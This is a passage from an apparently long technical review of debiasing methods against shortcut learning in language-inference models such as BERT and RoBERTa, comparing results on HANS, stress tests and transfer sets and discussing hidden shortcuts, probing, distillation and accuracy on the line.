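For READ, this break-even share is 4.8 / 12.5, or about 38%, so READ gives a net gain only if more than that share of the inputs are like HANS. For product of experts, the share is 0.6 / 6.2, or about 10%.

| Model and method | ID | HANS | Break-even share |
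|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, product of experts | −0.6 | +5.6 | 10% |
| BERT, READ | −4.8 | +7.7 | 38% |
| RoBERTa, READ | −2.8 | +3.9 | 42% |
| RoBERTa, debiasing masks | −1.6 | +0.5 | 76% |
| RoBERTa, LWBC | −3.5 | +0.3 | 92% |

FairFlow raises scores on both tests with all three models. Kernel whitening lowers BERT's scores on both, so no mix of the two kinds of input would justify using it with BERT.

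The calculation assumes that the inputs are a mixture of exactly two kinds, and that the model is as accurate on each kind as it was in the tests. The word-overlap shortcut fails on half of the pairs in HANS, so if 38% of the inputs are like HANS, about 19% of all inputs conflict with the shortcut. In the MNLI training set, fewer than 0.1% do. A system whose users write sentences like those in MNLI would therefore be far below READ's break-even share.

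The inputs may also include ordinary sentence pairs from a different source, like those in SNLI, on which READ lost 7.1 points. If 30% of the inputs were like SNLI, about 44% of all inputs would have to be like HANS before READ's gains outweighed its losses.

Another assumption is that all mistakes are equally bad. Someone checking contracts, where "The buyer indemnifies the seller" and "The seller indemnifies the buyer" must never be confused, might count a mistake on a HANS-like pair as five times as bad. The HANS gain then has five times the weight, and READ's break-even share drops to about 11%.

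The result is also sensitive to small errors in the ID change. If product of experts really lost 1.2 points on MNLI instead of 0.6, its break-even share would be 18%, and if it lost nothing, there would be no trade-off. The sampling error of a single MNLI score is about 0.4 points, so this range is realistic.

Wang and colleagues defend READ's loss on MNLI by arguing that real systems meet far more varied inputs than their training data contain, so generalization matters more than the ID score. One can check this argument using the break-even share. In their own results, which are better for READ than those in the *FairFlow* paper, READ loses 5.2 points on MNLI and gains 12.9 on HANS, so the break-even share is about 29%.

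They also point out that a user can keep READ's biased model at test time and use the combined prediction instead of the main model's alone. The same trained system then has two settings:

| Setting (BERT) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| READ, combined prediction | 83.6 | 64.8 |
| READ, main model alone | 79.6 | 73.1 |

Applying the formula to each pair of neighbouring rows shows that plain BERT is best if fewer than about 21% of inputs are like HANS, the combined prediction is best between 21% and 33%, and the main model alone is best above that. Choosing between them requires no retraining, only an estimate of q. This could be estimated by collecting a few hundred real inputs and counting how many have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise.

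### How far to trust a difference

Cheng and Amiri's undebiased BERT scores 60.7 on HANS in their main comparison and 56.2 in their ablation study, where they test parts of their method separately. Its other three scores differ less: 84.4 and 84.6 on the ID test, 55.8 and 57.3 on the stress tests, and 80.1 and 80.3 on SNLI. The full FairFlow model has the same scores in both, so its HANS gain is 7.7 points over the first baseline and 12.2 over the second.

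That difference of 4.5 points is larger than many of the gains in the tables above. It is not surprising, since McCoy and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seeds can behave very differently on HANS. Other published scores for plain BERT-base on HANS include 60.2 from Wang and colleagues, 62.0 from Meissner and colleagues (a five-run average) and 62.4 in *DBR*.

Comparisons that collect results from several papers can mix these baselines. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) lists HANS scores from earlier work next to their gains over its own baseline. Subtracting the gain from the score gives a baseline of about 64.8 for six entries, but 61.5 for one product-of-experts entry, which has a score of 67.9 and a listed gain of 6.4. Against the 64.8 baseline, that entry's gain would be about 3.1 points, about half the listed gain.

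Re-running a rival's method brings in another kind of uncertainty. IEGDB's developers had not released their code, so Cheng and Amiri wrote their own version. It scored 67.2 on HANS, and they note that this is 5.2 points below the published 72.4 and may be due to details of the original that they could not know. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same method has 65.7.) IEGDB isn't the only rival that scored lower than in its own paper:

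| Method (BERT) | HANS, published | HANS, in the *FairFlow* comparison |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| IEGDB | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| Kernel whitening | 70.1 and 70.9 (two versions) | 60.5 |
| Debiasing masks | 67.9 and 68.7 (two biased models) | 60.8 |

FairFlow itself scores 68.4 on HANS. By the published figures, three of these methods would score higher and the fourth would score about the same.

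The published figures can't simply be taken as correct, because each comes from a different set-up and developers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* selects models by their HANS score and describes this as following earlier work, so some published scores are probably inflated. But such inflation can't explain the gap for READ, because Wang and colleagues chose their models by in-distribution score and averaged five runs.

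Some of Cheng and Amiri's re-runs also look odd. Kernel whitening gained 9 to 10 points on HANS over the baseline that Gao and colleagues list, but lost 0.2 points when Cheng and Amiri ran it. Cheng and Amiri's model with debiasing masks has nearly the same ID and HANS scores as plain BERT, as if the mask had removed almost nothing. A shorter search might be the reason, since Meissner and colleagues needed 12 passes over the training data to find their masks, but this is a guess. For READ, Cheng and Amiri list about 28 million extra parameters and Wang and colleagues list 5.3 million, so the two versions may not be the same model.

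It is safest to use the comparison to judge how well these methods work when someone else applies them, not to rank them.

Several of the average gains Cheng and Amiri state in their text match the results for BERT alone, although their main comparison averages all three language models. The table compares four of their statements about stress scores with the results, averaged over the three tasks.

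| Statement | Stated | BERT only | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFlow's product-of-experts version beats ordinary product of experts by | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| The same version beats debiasing masks by | 12.3 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| Debiasing masks fall below the baseline by | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Kernel whitening falls below the baseline by | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Each difference has the same direction either way, but shrinks by more than half. For the last two rows, most of the deficit on BERT comes from the gene and phenotype task, where the two methods lost 9.7 and 12.3 points. They beat the baseline on the QQP stress test. Cheng and Amiri attribute these deficits to the stress tests of Naik and colleagues, which cover only inference and on which the losses were about 2 points.

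In the paper, the product-of-experts version is reported to beat debiasing masks by 11.0 points on the challenge sets, but this figure also appears to be a slip. With BERT, the differences are 6.7 points on HANS and 4.2 on PAWS, which add up to 10.9 and average 5.5.

The paper's introduction gives FairFlow's average gain as 10.2 points on stress tests and 3.7 on transfer tests. The average stress-test gain over the baseline is 9.5 points for BERT and 4.6 across all three models. Much of this comes from one result, BERT's rise from 59.3 to 78.4 on the QQP stress test. RoBERTa gained 4.9 points on the same test. QQP is also the stress test whose labels are partly a matter of judgement.

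The transfer gain of 3.7 also matches BERT. It is the average of a small gain of 1.0 points of accuracy on SNLI and a gain of 6.5 points of F1 on MRPC, where the score is still below the floor.

### Which corruptions matter

FairFlow trains a model to make undecided predictions on six kinds of corrupted input. To find out which of them matter, Cheng and Amiri trained BERT on MNLI with each one alone, and then with each one left out. Without corruption the model scored 57.3 on the stress tests, 56.2 on HANS and 80.3 on SNLI. With all six it scored 63.6, 68.4 and 81.1. ID accuracy stayed between 84.5 and 84.9 throughout.

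| Corruption | Alone: stress | HANS | SNLI | Left out: stress | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise removed | 61.6 | 65.5 | 80.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 80.6 |
| Hypothesis removed | 61.6 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 80.6 |
| Half the words removed | 62.1 | 64.2 | 80.0 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Words shuffled | 62.1 | 63.9 | 80.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| First two layers only | 62.0 | 65.4 | 80.4 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 80.4 |
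| 90% of the representation set to zero | 62.3 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 80.4 |

Any one corruption gives most of the benefit of using all six. Each alone adds 4.3 to 5.0 points on the stress tests, compared with 6.3 for all six, and 7.7 to 10.3 points on HANS, compared with 12.2. Pairs add little more. Cheng and Amiri tried eight pairs, each combining a corruption of the text with one of the model's computation, and these added 8.8 to 10.6 points on HANS.

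The best and worst single corruptions differ by 2.6 points on HANS, less than the 4.5 points between the undebiased baseline's two scores, so the table doesn't support ranking the corruptions.

Some numbers in the right half of the table are probably copying errors. In the first four rows, the stress and SNLI scores for leaving a corruption out are identical to those for using it alone, and two such different ways of training are very unlikely to agree to the decimal in four rows. On HANS, a model scores 66.5 when trained with only the zeroed representation, 62.5 with all the corruptions except the two-layer one, and 68.4 with all six. So five corruptions would do worse than one, and six would do better than either, which is possible but strange.

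Removing the premise and removing the hypothesis worked about equally well, and Cheng and Amiri conclude that MNLI may have as many shortcuts in its premises as in its hypotheses. That is unlikely, because MNLI pairs each premise with one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone gives a model almost no information about the label. The gain from training a model to be undecided about a lone premise therefore probably comes from something more general than removing a premise shortcut, such as making the model less confident whenever it can't compare two sentences.

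Using corrupted inputs made more difference than the choice of loss. With BERT on MNLI, the contrastive version of FairFlow scored 63.6 on the stress tests and 68.4 on HANS. The version that uses the corrupted inputs as the biased model in product of experts scored 62.3 and 67.5, and the version with the focal loss scored 62.8 and 67.9.

The answer a model is trained to give on corrupted inputs does seem to matter. In a separate experiment, Cheng and Amiri added corrupted pairs labelled "not entailment" to the ordinary training set and kept the usual loss. Plain BERT gained 3.3 points on the stress tests but only 0.3 on HANS, where FairFlow gained 7.7 over the same baseline. With a fixed label, the model can learn that corrupted pairs are not entailed while still relying on word overlap for intact ones.

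They also added these pairs to the training of five of the rival methods. The average stress gain across datasets was 5.8 points, according to the paper's introduction. On MNLI, the only dataset Cheng and Amiri list these scores for, the five stress gains range from 0 to 3.3 points and average 1.7. HANS scores changed by −0.1 to +1.4 points. The largest effect was on READ's transfer score on SNLI, which rose from 73.0 to 77.2, recovering more than half of what READ had lost there.

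## Why a gain on one test does not carry over to another

In Cheng and Amiri's comparison, most of the rival methods that raised accuracy on HANS did not raise it on the stress tests or on SNLI. Noise and uneven re-runs partly explain this. Other experiments suggest that the models and their training data also contribute, and several causes can act at once.

### Moving to another shortcut

Stopping a model from using one shortcut doesn't control what it uses instead. Nobody can check this in a real dataset, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six small tasks and planted the shortcuts themselves. Each task is to assign one of two labels to a pair of sequences, which are lists of ten numbers in three tasks and sentences in the other three. In the lexical task, for example, "What the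 group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness" form an entailment because the last words are synonyms. If the last words are antonyms, the pair is a non-entailment.

The training data contain two shortcuts. The targeted one is a single word, with "like" in place of "hate" in some entailments and "love" in some non-entailments. The hidden one is a pair of opening phrases, one added to each sentence, that are either "What we think" or "What we believe". The two phrases match in entailments and differ in non-entailments. The biased model captures only the targeted shortcut and gives each label a probability of 0.5 when that shortcut is absent.

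Ravichander and colleagues measure reliance on a shortcut as the share of test pairs containing it where the model's answer matches the label the shortcut suggests. A share of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence, and 1.0 means it decides every answer. They also use a test set that contains neither shortcut, and they train BERT with five seeds for each method.

In the lexical task, all three debiasing methods reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut from 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.50. The table shows how they affected reliance on the hidden shortcut and gives accuracy on the test set without shortcuts.

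| Task | Hidden shortcut: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Compare sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
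| Lexical | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| Logical (and/or) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| Commonsense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 |

In the lexical task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts followed the hidden shortcut almost every time, and their accuracy without shortcuts barely changed. A challenge set for the targeted shortcut would show complete success. The ID score would show little, because the hidden shortcut still predicts the label in that data. A challenge set for the hidden shortcut would show a loss.

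Reweighting losses are likely to make a model switch from the targeted shortcut to another. They take weight away from the pairs that the targeted shortcut solves, so training depends mostly on the other pairs, where the opening phrases are as good a clue as before. A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports that when two features go together in the training data, classifiers usually learn the stronger one, with strength measured separately for each classification method. If that holds generally, a model that loses its strongest clue will turn to the next strongest, which may or may not be the feature the task is meant to teach.

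Hidden reliance rose consistently only with reweighting and product of experts, although Ravichander and colleagues call the increase consistent without this qualification. Confidence regularization lowered hidden reliance in three of the six tasks. The size of the increase also depended on how hard the task was. In the easiest number task, hidden reliance rose by 0.07 at most. Accuracy on that task stayed at about 94% with reweighting and product of experts, but fell to 85.5% with confidence regularization.

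One objection is that planted shortcuts are cleaner than real ones. The tasks contain at most two shortcuts and no wrong labels, and a real dataset may not have a second shortcut as convenient as a repeated phrase. When Ravichander and colleagues increased label noise in the lexical task, the ordinary and confidence-regularized models relied more on the targeted shortcut, while the other methods relied more on the hidden one. They also repeated the three sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer model, and found largely the same behaviour. There is some evidence from natural data too. According to Cheng and colleagues, Zhiheng Li and others showed in 2023 that image datasets can contain several shortcuts and that suppressing one may strengthen another.

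### Shortcuts that stay in the representation

Debiasing could also change a model's answers while leaving the shortcut inside it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used probes to look for the shortcut. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an example from a model's internal representation of it. If the probe does well, the representation contains information about that property.

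They froze a fine-tuned BERT and trained linear probes on its summary vector for each pair. The probes predicted whether a pair has a shortcut feature, such as a hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise. For each feature, the data included all the pairs that have it and an equal number that don't.

A probe's accuracy says little about how easy the information is to find, so Mendelson and Belinkov measured how many bits it takes to send the property labels to someone who already has the representations. They send the labels in blocks. A probe trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one, and better predictions make the block cheaper to send. The compression is

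C = N · log₂ K / L,

where N is the number of labels, K the number of classes and L the total number of bits. If the representation is no help, C is about 1.

For the unbroken-stretch feature in MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Eight debiased models had compressions between 3.9 and 4.7, so the shortcut was easier to extract from them than from the ordinary model. They also scored 13% to 58% on the non-entailed HANS pairs of this type, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary model. The correlation between gain on HANS and compression was 0.626.

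With only eight models, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The other correlations are between 0.67 and 0.76 for the three on SNLI, 0.36 for word overlap on MNLI, and −0.26 for negation words on MNLI. Changing one method at a time gives better evidence. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising the exponent of the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, compression rose.

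A likely reason is that a model has to detect the shortcut to answer against it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with two planted tokens, the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's expected error, which would also require it to represent the shortcut.

Ravichander and colleagues object that a probe shows what information is present, which may differ from what the model uses to decide, so they measured predictions instead. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that more extractable shortcuts are not necessarily a bad sign, since some of that information, such as information about negation, may help a model generalise. In their SNLI results, the unbroken-stretch feature was harder to extract from two debiased models than from the ordinary model (4.4 and 4.5, against 5.4), and both debiased models still gained on HANS.

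Of the proposed causes, leftover shortcut information explains the least about why the four tests disagree. All four use a frozen model, so information that its final layer ignores does not affect its predictions. The leftover information matters more if someone trains the model further on other data, because the model could learn to connect the shortcut to the label again. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test whether this happens.

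### Tasks the model cannot do

Removing a shortcut helps only if the model can do the task some other way. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by leaving the hidden shortcut out of the training data, so that only the targeted one remained, and then debiasing against it. The table shows accuracy on test pairs without that shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
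|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Compare sums | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Divisibility of sums | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical (and/or) | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Debiasing clearly helped in one of six tasks, where the model only had to compare the first numbers of two lists. BERT could learn that comparison, but the shortcut had been interfering. In the commonsense and divisibility tasks, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, with or without debiasing. The best commonsense result, 52.8% on 1,095 test pairs, is within two standard errors of 50%.

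The commonsense task comes from DPR, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one pair, a sniper shot a terrorist "because he had orders", and the hypothesis says that the sniper had the orders. Models trained on SNLI, debiased or not, scored close to 50% on DPR in the transfer tests. This is probably because none of them could resolve the pronouns, so there was no gain to carry over.

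It may be too strong to say that BERT cannot do the commonsense task, because the training set for that task has only 2,080 pairs, while the logical one has 20,000. Ravichander and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each task with the same kind of bit count that Mendelson and Belinkov use. The logical and commonsense tasks look equally hard, at 477 and 480 bits for 476 labels, which means that BERT learned nothing useful from so few examples of either. With 20,000 pairs, it solved the logical task almost perfectly. More data might also have helped with the commonsense task, and so might a better model, since systems trained on far more text than BERT have since become good at resolving such pronouns.

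The divisibility task is a clearer case. It asks whether the sum of five numbers is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. BERT needed 16,426 bits to send the labels of a test set with 16,417 pairs, or about one bit per label, so it found no pattern. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can work when a model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut, and that it cannot give a model an ability it lacks.

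### Too few exceptions in the training data

Some patterns are hard for a model to learn, but it could learn them from enough examples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counted the examples available. In MNLI, 727 non-entailed pairs have a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise, as in HANS. McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, found 261 exceptions to the overlap rule. In QQP, 247 non-duplicate pairs have two questions made up of the same words, as in PAWS. These shortcut-conflicting examples make up less than 0.2% of each training set.

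Pretrained models can learn from the few MNLI training pairs that have high word overlap but are not entailed. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, and the same network without pretraining scored 49.9%. To test whether these pairs were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy dropped steeply, and at a removal rate of 6.4% most pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. So pretraining made the models better at learning from a few examples already in the training data, but didn't teach them to handle word order in general.

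Gains on HANS mostly do not carry over to PAWS. Going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 77.1% but PAWS accuracy only from 36.1% to 39.5%. Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90%. HANS pairs come from 30 templates and average 9.2 words, whereas PAWS pairs average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred exceptions may be enough to learn the kind of pattern in HANS but far too few for the kind in PAWS.

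The exceptions are also unevenly spread across the three versions of the shortcut that HANS tests. Of the 727 in MNLI, 85% belong to the broadest version, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. This leaves only about 110 for the other two. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on several datasets at once, accuracy on the rearranged pairs rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, but accuracy on pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise barely changed, from 52.7% to 53.1%.

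Their multi-task training gives each dataset its own final layer on top of a shared BERT. For QQP, the extra datasets were MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The table shows which examples produced the gain on PAWS.

| Training of BERT | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| QQP with the extra datasets | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| The same, minus 228 random QQP pairs | 91.3 | 44.3 |
| The same, minus 228 QQP exceptions | 91.3 | 38.2 |
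| The same, minus 727 MNLI exceptions | 91.3 | 44.3 |

Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 training pairs lowered accuracy on PAWS by 7.7 points and left accuracy on QQP unchanged. Nearly all the benefit of the extra datasets thus came from helping BERT learn from these few exceptions in QQP. Even so, 45.9% accuracy is far below the 71.8% that a classifier gets on PAWS by always answering "not a duplicate".

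On this account, reweighting training pairs can make the exceptions count for more, but it cannot add patterns that the training data lacks. MNLI has some pairs like those in HANS but probably almost none that end in an irrelevant "and true is true", so reweighting its pairs can improve results on HANS without improving them on the stress test that adds that phrase.

BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Using a development set from the training source to decide when to stop therefore ends training too early for HANS. Some of the apparent gain from a debiasing method could come from comparing it with an undertrained baseline, although other groups have reached about 62% on HANS with three passes.

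Tu and colleagues propose larger models and more varied data as the remedy, arguing that these could avoid the usual trade-off with ID accuracy. Their results only partly support this. Multi-task training raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 5.7 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy by 0.8. With RoBERTa-base, it lowered both by about a point.

### Losses in distillation

A gain can also disappear after training, when developers compress a model. In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Cheng and colleagues tested whether debiasing lasts through this step, using four families of models in five sizes on two text tasks and two image tasks, with three seeds per experiment. For text, the OOD and transfer tests were the same as FairFlow's. For images, the OOD score was accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples.

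The gap between teachers and students averaged 5.1 points on ID tests and 7.3 on OOD tests. Cheng and colleagues also list a change of 12.7 points in the distance between the two scores, which is more than changes of 5.1 and 7.3 could produce. The gap varied much more with student size on the transfer tests than on the OOD tests, where smaller students sometimes beat larger ones. So distillation can change a model's position on one test and leave it about the same on another. The two product-of-experts methods showed similar patterns, but kernel whitening showed a different one.

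Students agreed with their teachers more on ID than on OOD examples in most comparisons, and their representations in the middle and later layers diverged from the teacher's on OOD examples. This is unsurprising because students learn from the teacher's answers on ordinary training pairs, and a debiased model and a shortcut would choose different labels on few of those pairs.

The 7.3-point loss could instead come from size, because students are smaller than their teachers and small models do worse on every test. Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the student's size with the same debiasing method but no teacher. These differed from the distilled students by only 1.4 points on ID tests and 0.7 on OOD tests, so most of the loss comes from using a smaller model. Distillation did not pass on the teacher's advantage, but it did little harm compared with training a small model from the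 start.

Better data worked best of the three remedies. When teacher and student both trained on the filtered and generated pairs of Wu and colleagues (or, for the image models, on balanced groups), the gaps fell to 2.3 points on ID tests and 5.4 on OOD tests. Distilling in small steps from one size to the next gave gaps of 3.6 and 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights gave 4.7 and 6.5. A more capable teacher didn't reliably help. In one case, with ordinary training and the smallest student, a larger teacher widened the distance between the student's ID and OOD scores from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

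### Covering many shortcuts at once

If models move from one shortcut to the next, an obvious reply is to debias against all of them together. Liu and colleagues tried this on MNLI with three biased models, one for word overlap, one that sees only the hypothesis and one that knows only sentence lengths. They combined them in three ways. Multiplied weights is reweighting with

weight = (1 − b_y¹) · (1 − b_y²) · (1 − b_y³),

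where each factor uses one biased model's probability for the right label. Multiplied experts is product of experts with all three biased models in the product. For the ensemble, they trained three separate models, each reweighted against one shortcut, and combined their predictions at test time.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Multiplied weights | Multiplied experts | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
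| MNLI (ID) | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Misleading hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Misleading word clues | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Antonyms and synonyms | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
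| Four other datasets, average | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |

Both ways of combining the shortcuts in a single model scored below plain BERT on HANS, even though reweighting against overlap alone had reached 69.2%. The weighting formula may explain why. If one biased model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the pair keeps at most a tenth of its weight, whatever the other two predict. Only pairs that every shortcut gets wrong keep full weight, and these are few and may include many mislabelled ones. The sentence-length model also lowers HANS accuracy on its own, and it does the same in the combined loss. When the experts are multiplied, overlap and length probably provide some of the same evidence, which the product counts twice.

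The ensemble did better, matching or beating plain BERT on every row except one, where it lost half a point. But it needs three models at test time, and Liu and colleagues do not compare it with an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, so some of the gain could come from averaging. Although the ensemble fixed a shortcut with little loss on its other scores, its average over four transfer datasets (RTE, SICK, SciTail and the GLUE diagnostic pairs) rose by only 0.1 points.

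Other methods use one weak biased model in the hope that it captures every shortcut. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, re-ran several published methods with six seeds each and found large discrepancies between the published results and those from the released code. In their runs, plain BERT scored 84.7% on MNLI and 62.9% on HANS. Product of experts with a tiny BERT as the biased model scored 81.1% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS, and its HANS score varied by 1.5 points between runs.

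Their own method is meant to limit the drop in ID score by checking whether the two models rely on the same words. Where they do, it uses product of experts, and where they don't, it leans towards ordinary cross-entropy. It scored the same 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% on MNLI, recovering about half of the ID drop. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it lost nothing on the ID test and gained 10 points on an OOD set.

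Broader training data have worked better than broader losses. Liu and colleagues merged four inference datasets into 1.35 million pairs and trained RoBERTa-base on them. Compared with training on MNLI alone, HANS accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.0%, the average over their adversarial tests from 77.8% to 80.7%, and the average over the four other datasets from 62.0% to 63.4%. MNLI accuracy rose slightly. Rewriting existing MNLI pairs was less effective. Paraphrasing the hypotheses raised HANS accuracy by 2.7 points, but all four rewriting methods they tried lowered the average over the other datasets. They found no strategy that makes a model more robust on every adversarial test. A similar limit may apply to FairFlow's corruptions, any one of which gave most of the benefit of all six.

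Recent work on models that take both images and text further supports the reply. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of many different shortcuts and tested them on kinds of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on these unseen kinds rose as the number of shortcuts in training grew, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell. The paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts. One candidate is a tendency to avoid the obvious answer, which works on tests that contain only misleading examples.

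### When the scores rise and fall together

ID and OOD accuracy sometimes rise together. Liu and colleagues tested six pretrained models on MNLI and HANS, and the models rank in the same order on both, from BERT-base (83.5% and 63.8%) to RoBERTa-large (89.9% and 80.0%). Average accuracy on other datasets gives the same order with one swap. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. It seems to suggest that shortcuts rarely matter, because a model that relied on them more should do better on the ID test and worse on the OOD test.

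Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many OOD benchmarks are flawed because the shortcuts in them don't change in a way that would hurt a model. Using shortcuts therefore works as well on these benchmarks as on the ID test, and the two scores rise together. The same applies to a transfer test between two datasets that share their shortcuts.

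Averages can also hide the failure. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches an OOD dataset for groups of examples on which models with better ID scores do worse. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models to do this. They separated out examples that are simply hard to classify, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a shortcut. MIT also reports that, on chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high.

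A small theoretical model shows how the same shortcut can lead to both patterns. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, considers a task with two equally common labels and two clues. The real clue has a correlation γ with the label everywhere, and the shortcut has a correlation ρ that depends on the dataset. The real clue is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the shortcut with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Li proves that logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights ends up following the shortcut when

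ρ_train > γ,

and that the resulting model then does worse than the real clue on a test set only when

ρ_test < γ.

The training data decide which clue the model adopts, and the test data decide whether the choice does any harm.

In Li's numerical example, γ is 0.55 and ρ_train is 0.80, so the real clue is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The model follows the shortcut, and more data of the same kind makes this more certain. If training picks the clue that makes fewer errors on n examples, then by Li's bound the probability of choosing the shortcut is at least 99% when n is 600.

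Now suppose that a perfect debiasing method makes the model follow the real clue instead. The formulas give its effect on four test sets:

| Test data | ρ_test | Following the shortcut | Following the real clue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.80 | 90.0% | 77.5% | −12.5 |
| Similar dataset, shortcut slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85.0% | 77.5% | −7.5 |
| Dataset where the shortcut is uninformative | 0 | 50.0% | 77.5% | +27.5 |
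| Challenge set, shortcut usually wrong | −0.30 | 35.0% | 77.5% | +42.5 |

The method works completely in every row, but we can't tell from a gain in the last row whether the result in the second row improved or got worse.

The model also covers the case where the real clue is always right (γ = 1). Training still gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to cause an error on any test set. A model can therefore contain a trace of the shortcut and still be perfectly accurate, which supports the objection to probes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) had earlier traced failures on even such easy tasks to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that shortcuts create in the training data.

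Two other theoretical papers give similar reasons why ID and OOD scores can differ. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) splits a model into a structured part and a shortcut part. ID performance depends mainly on how well the shortcut part fits the training data, and OOD performance on how well the structured part fits, so penalising the shortcut part more strongly in training can improve OOD scores while ID scores stay flat. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a shortcut that is simpler than the real rule and agrees with it on every training example. A preference for simple rules works well on new examples from the same source, but here it selects the wrong rule. Reweighting the training examples cannot prevent this, because none of them contradicts the shortcut.

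Li's model is far simpler than language inference. It has two labels and two clues that err independently, and it treats the strength of the real clue as fixed. In practice, better pretraining probably makes the real clue stronger. If γ rises from 0.55 to 0.85 in the example, it exceeds ρ_train, so a model trained in the ordinary way uses the real clue and reaches 92.5% accuracy on all four test sets, higher than the shortcut gave on any of them. This is consistent with the scores of the six pretrained models rising together, while debiasing a single BERT with its existing γ made its scores diverge.

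## The same tests applied to large language models

RoBERTa improved on BERT's pretraining, and large language models (LLMs) go much further. Developers train them on a large part of the web, then on instructions and examples from many tasks. Users usually get an inference label by describing the task in a prompt and asking for a one-word answer, without fine-tuning the model on MNLI. These differences change what the four tests measure. They also raise the question of whether the test examples were in the training data, which rarely came up with BERT.

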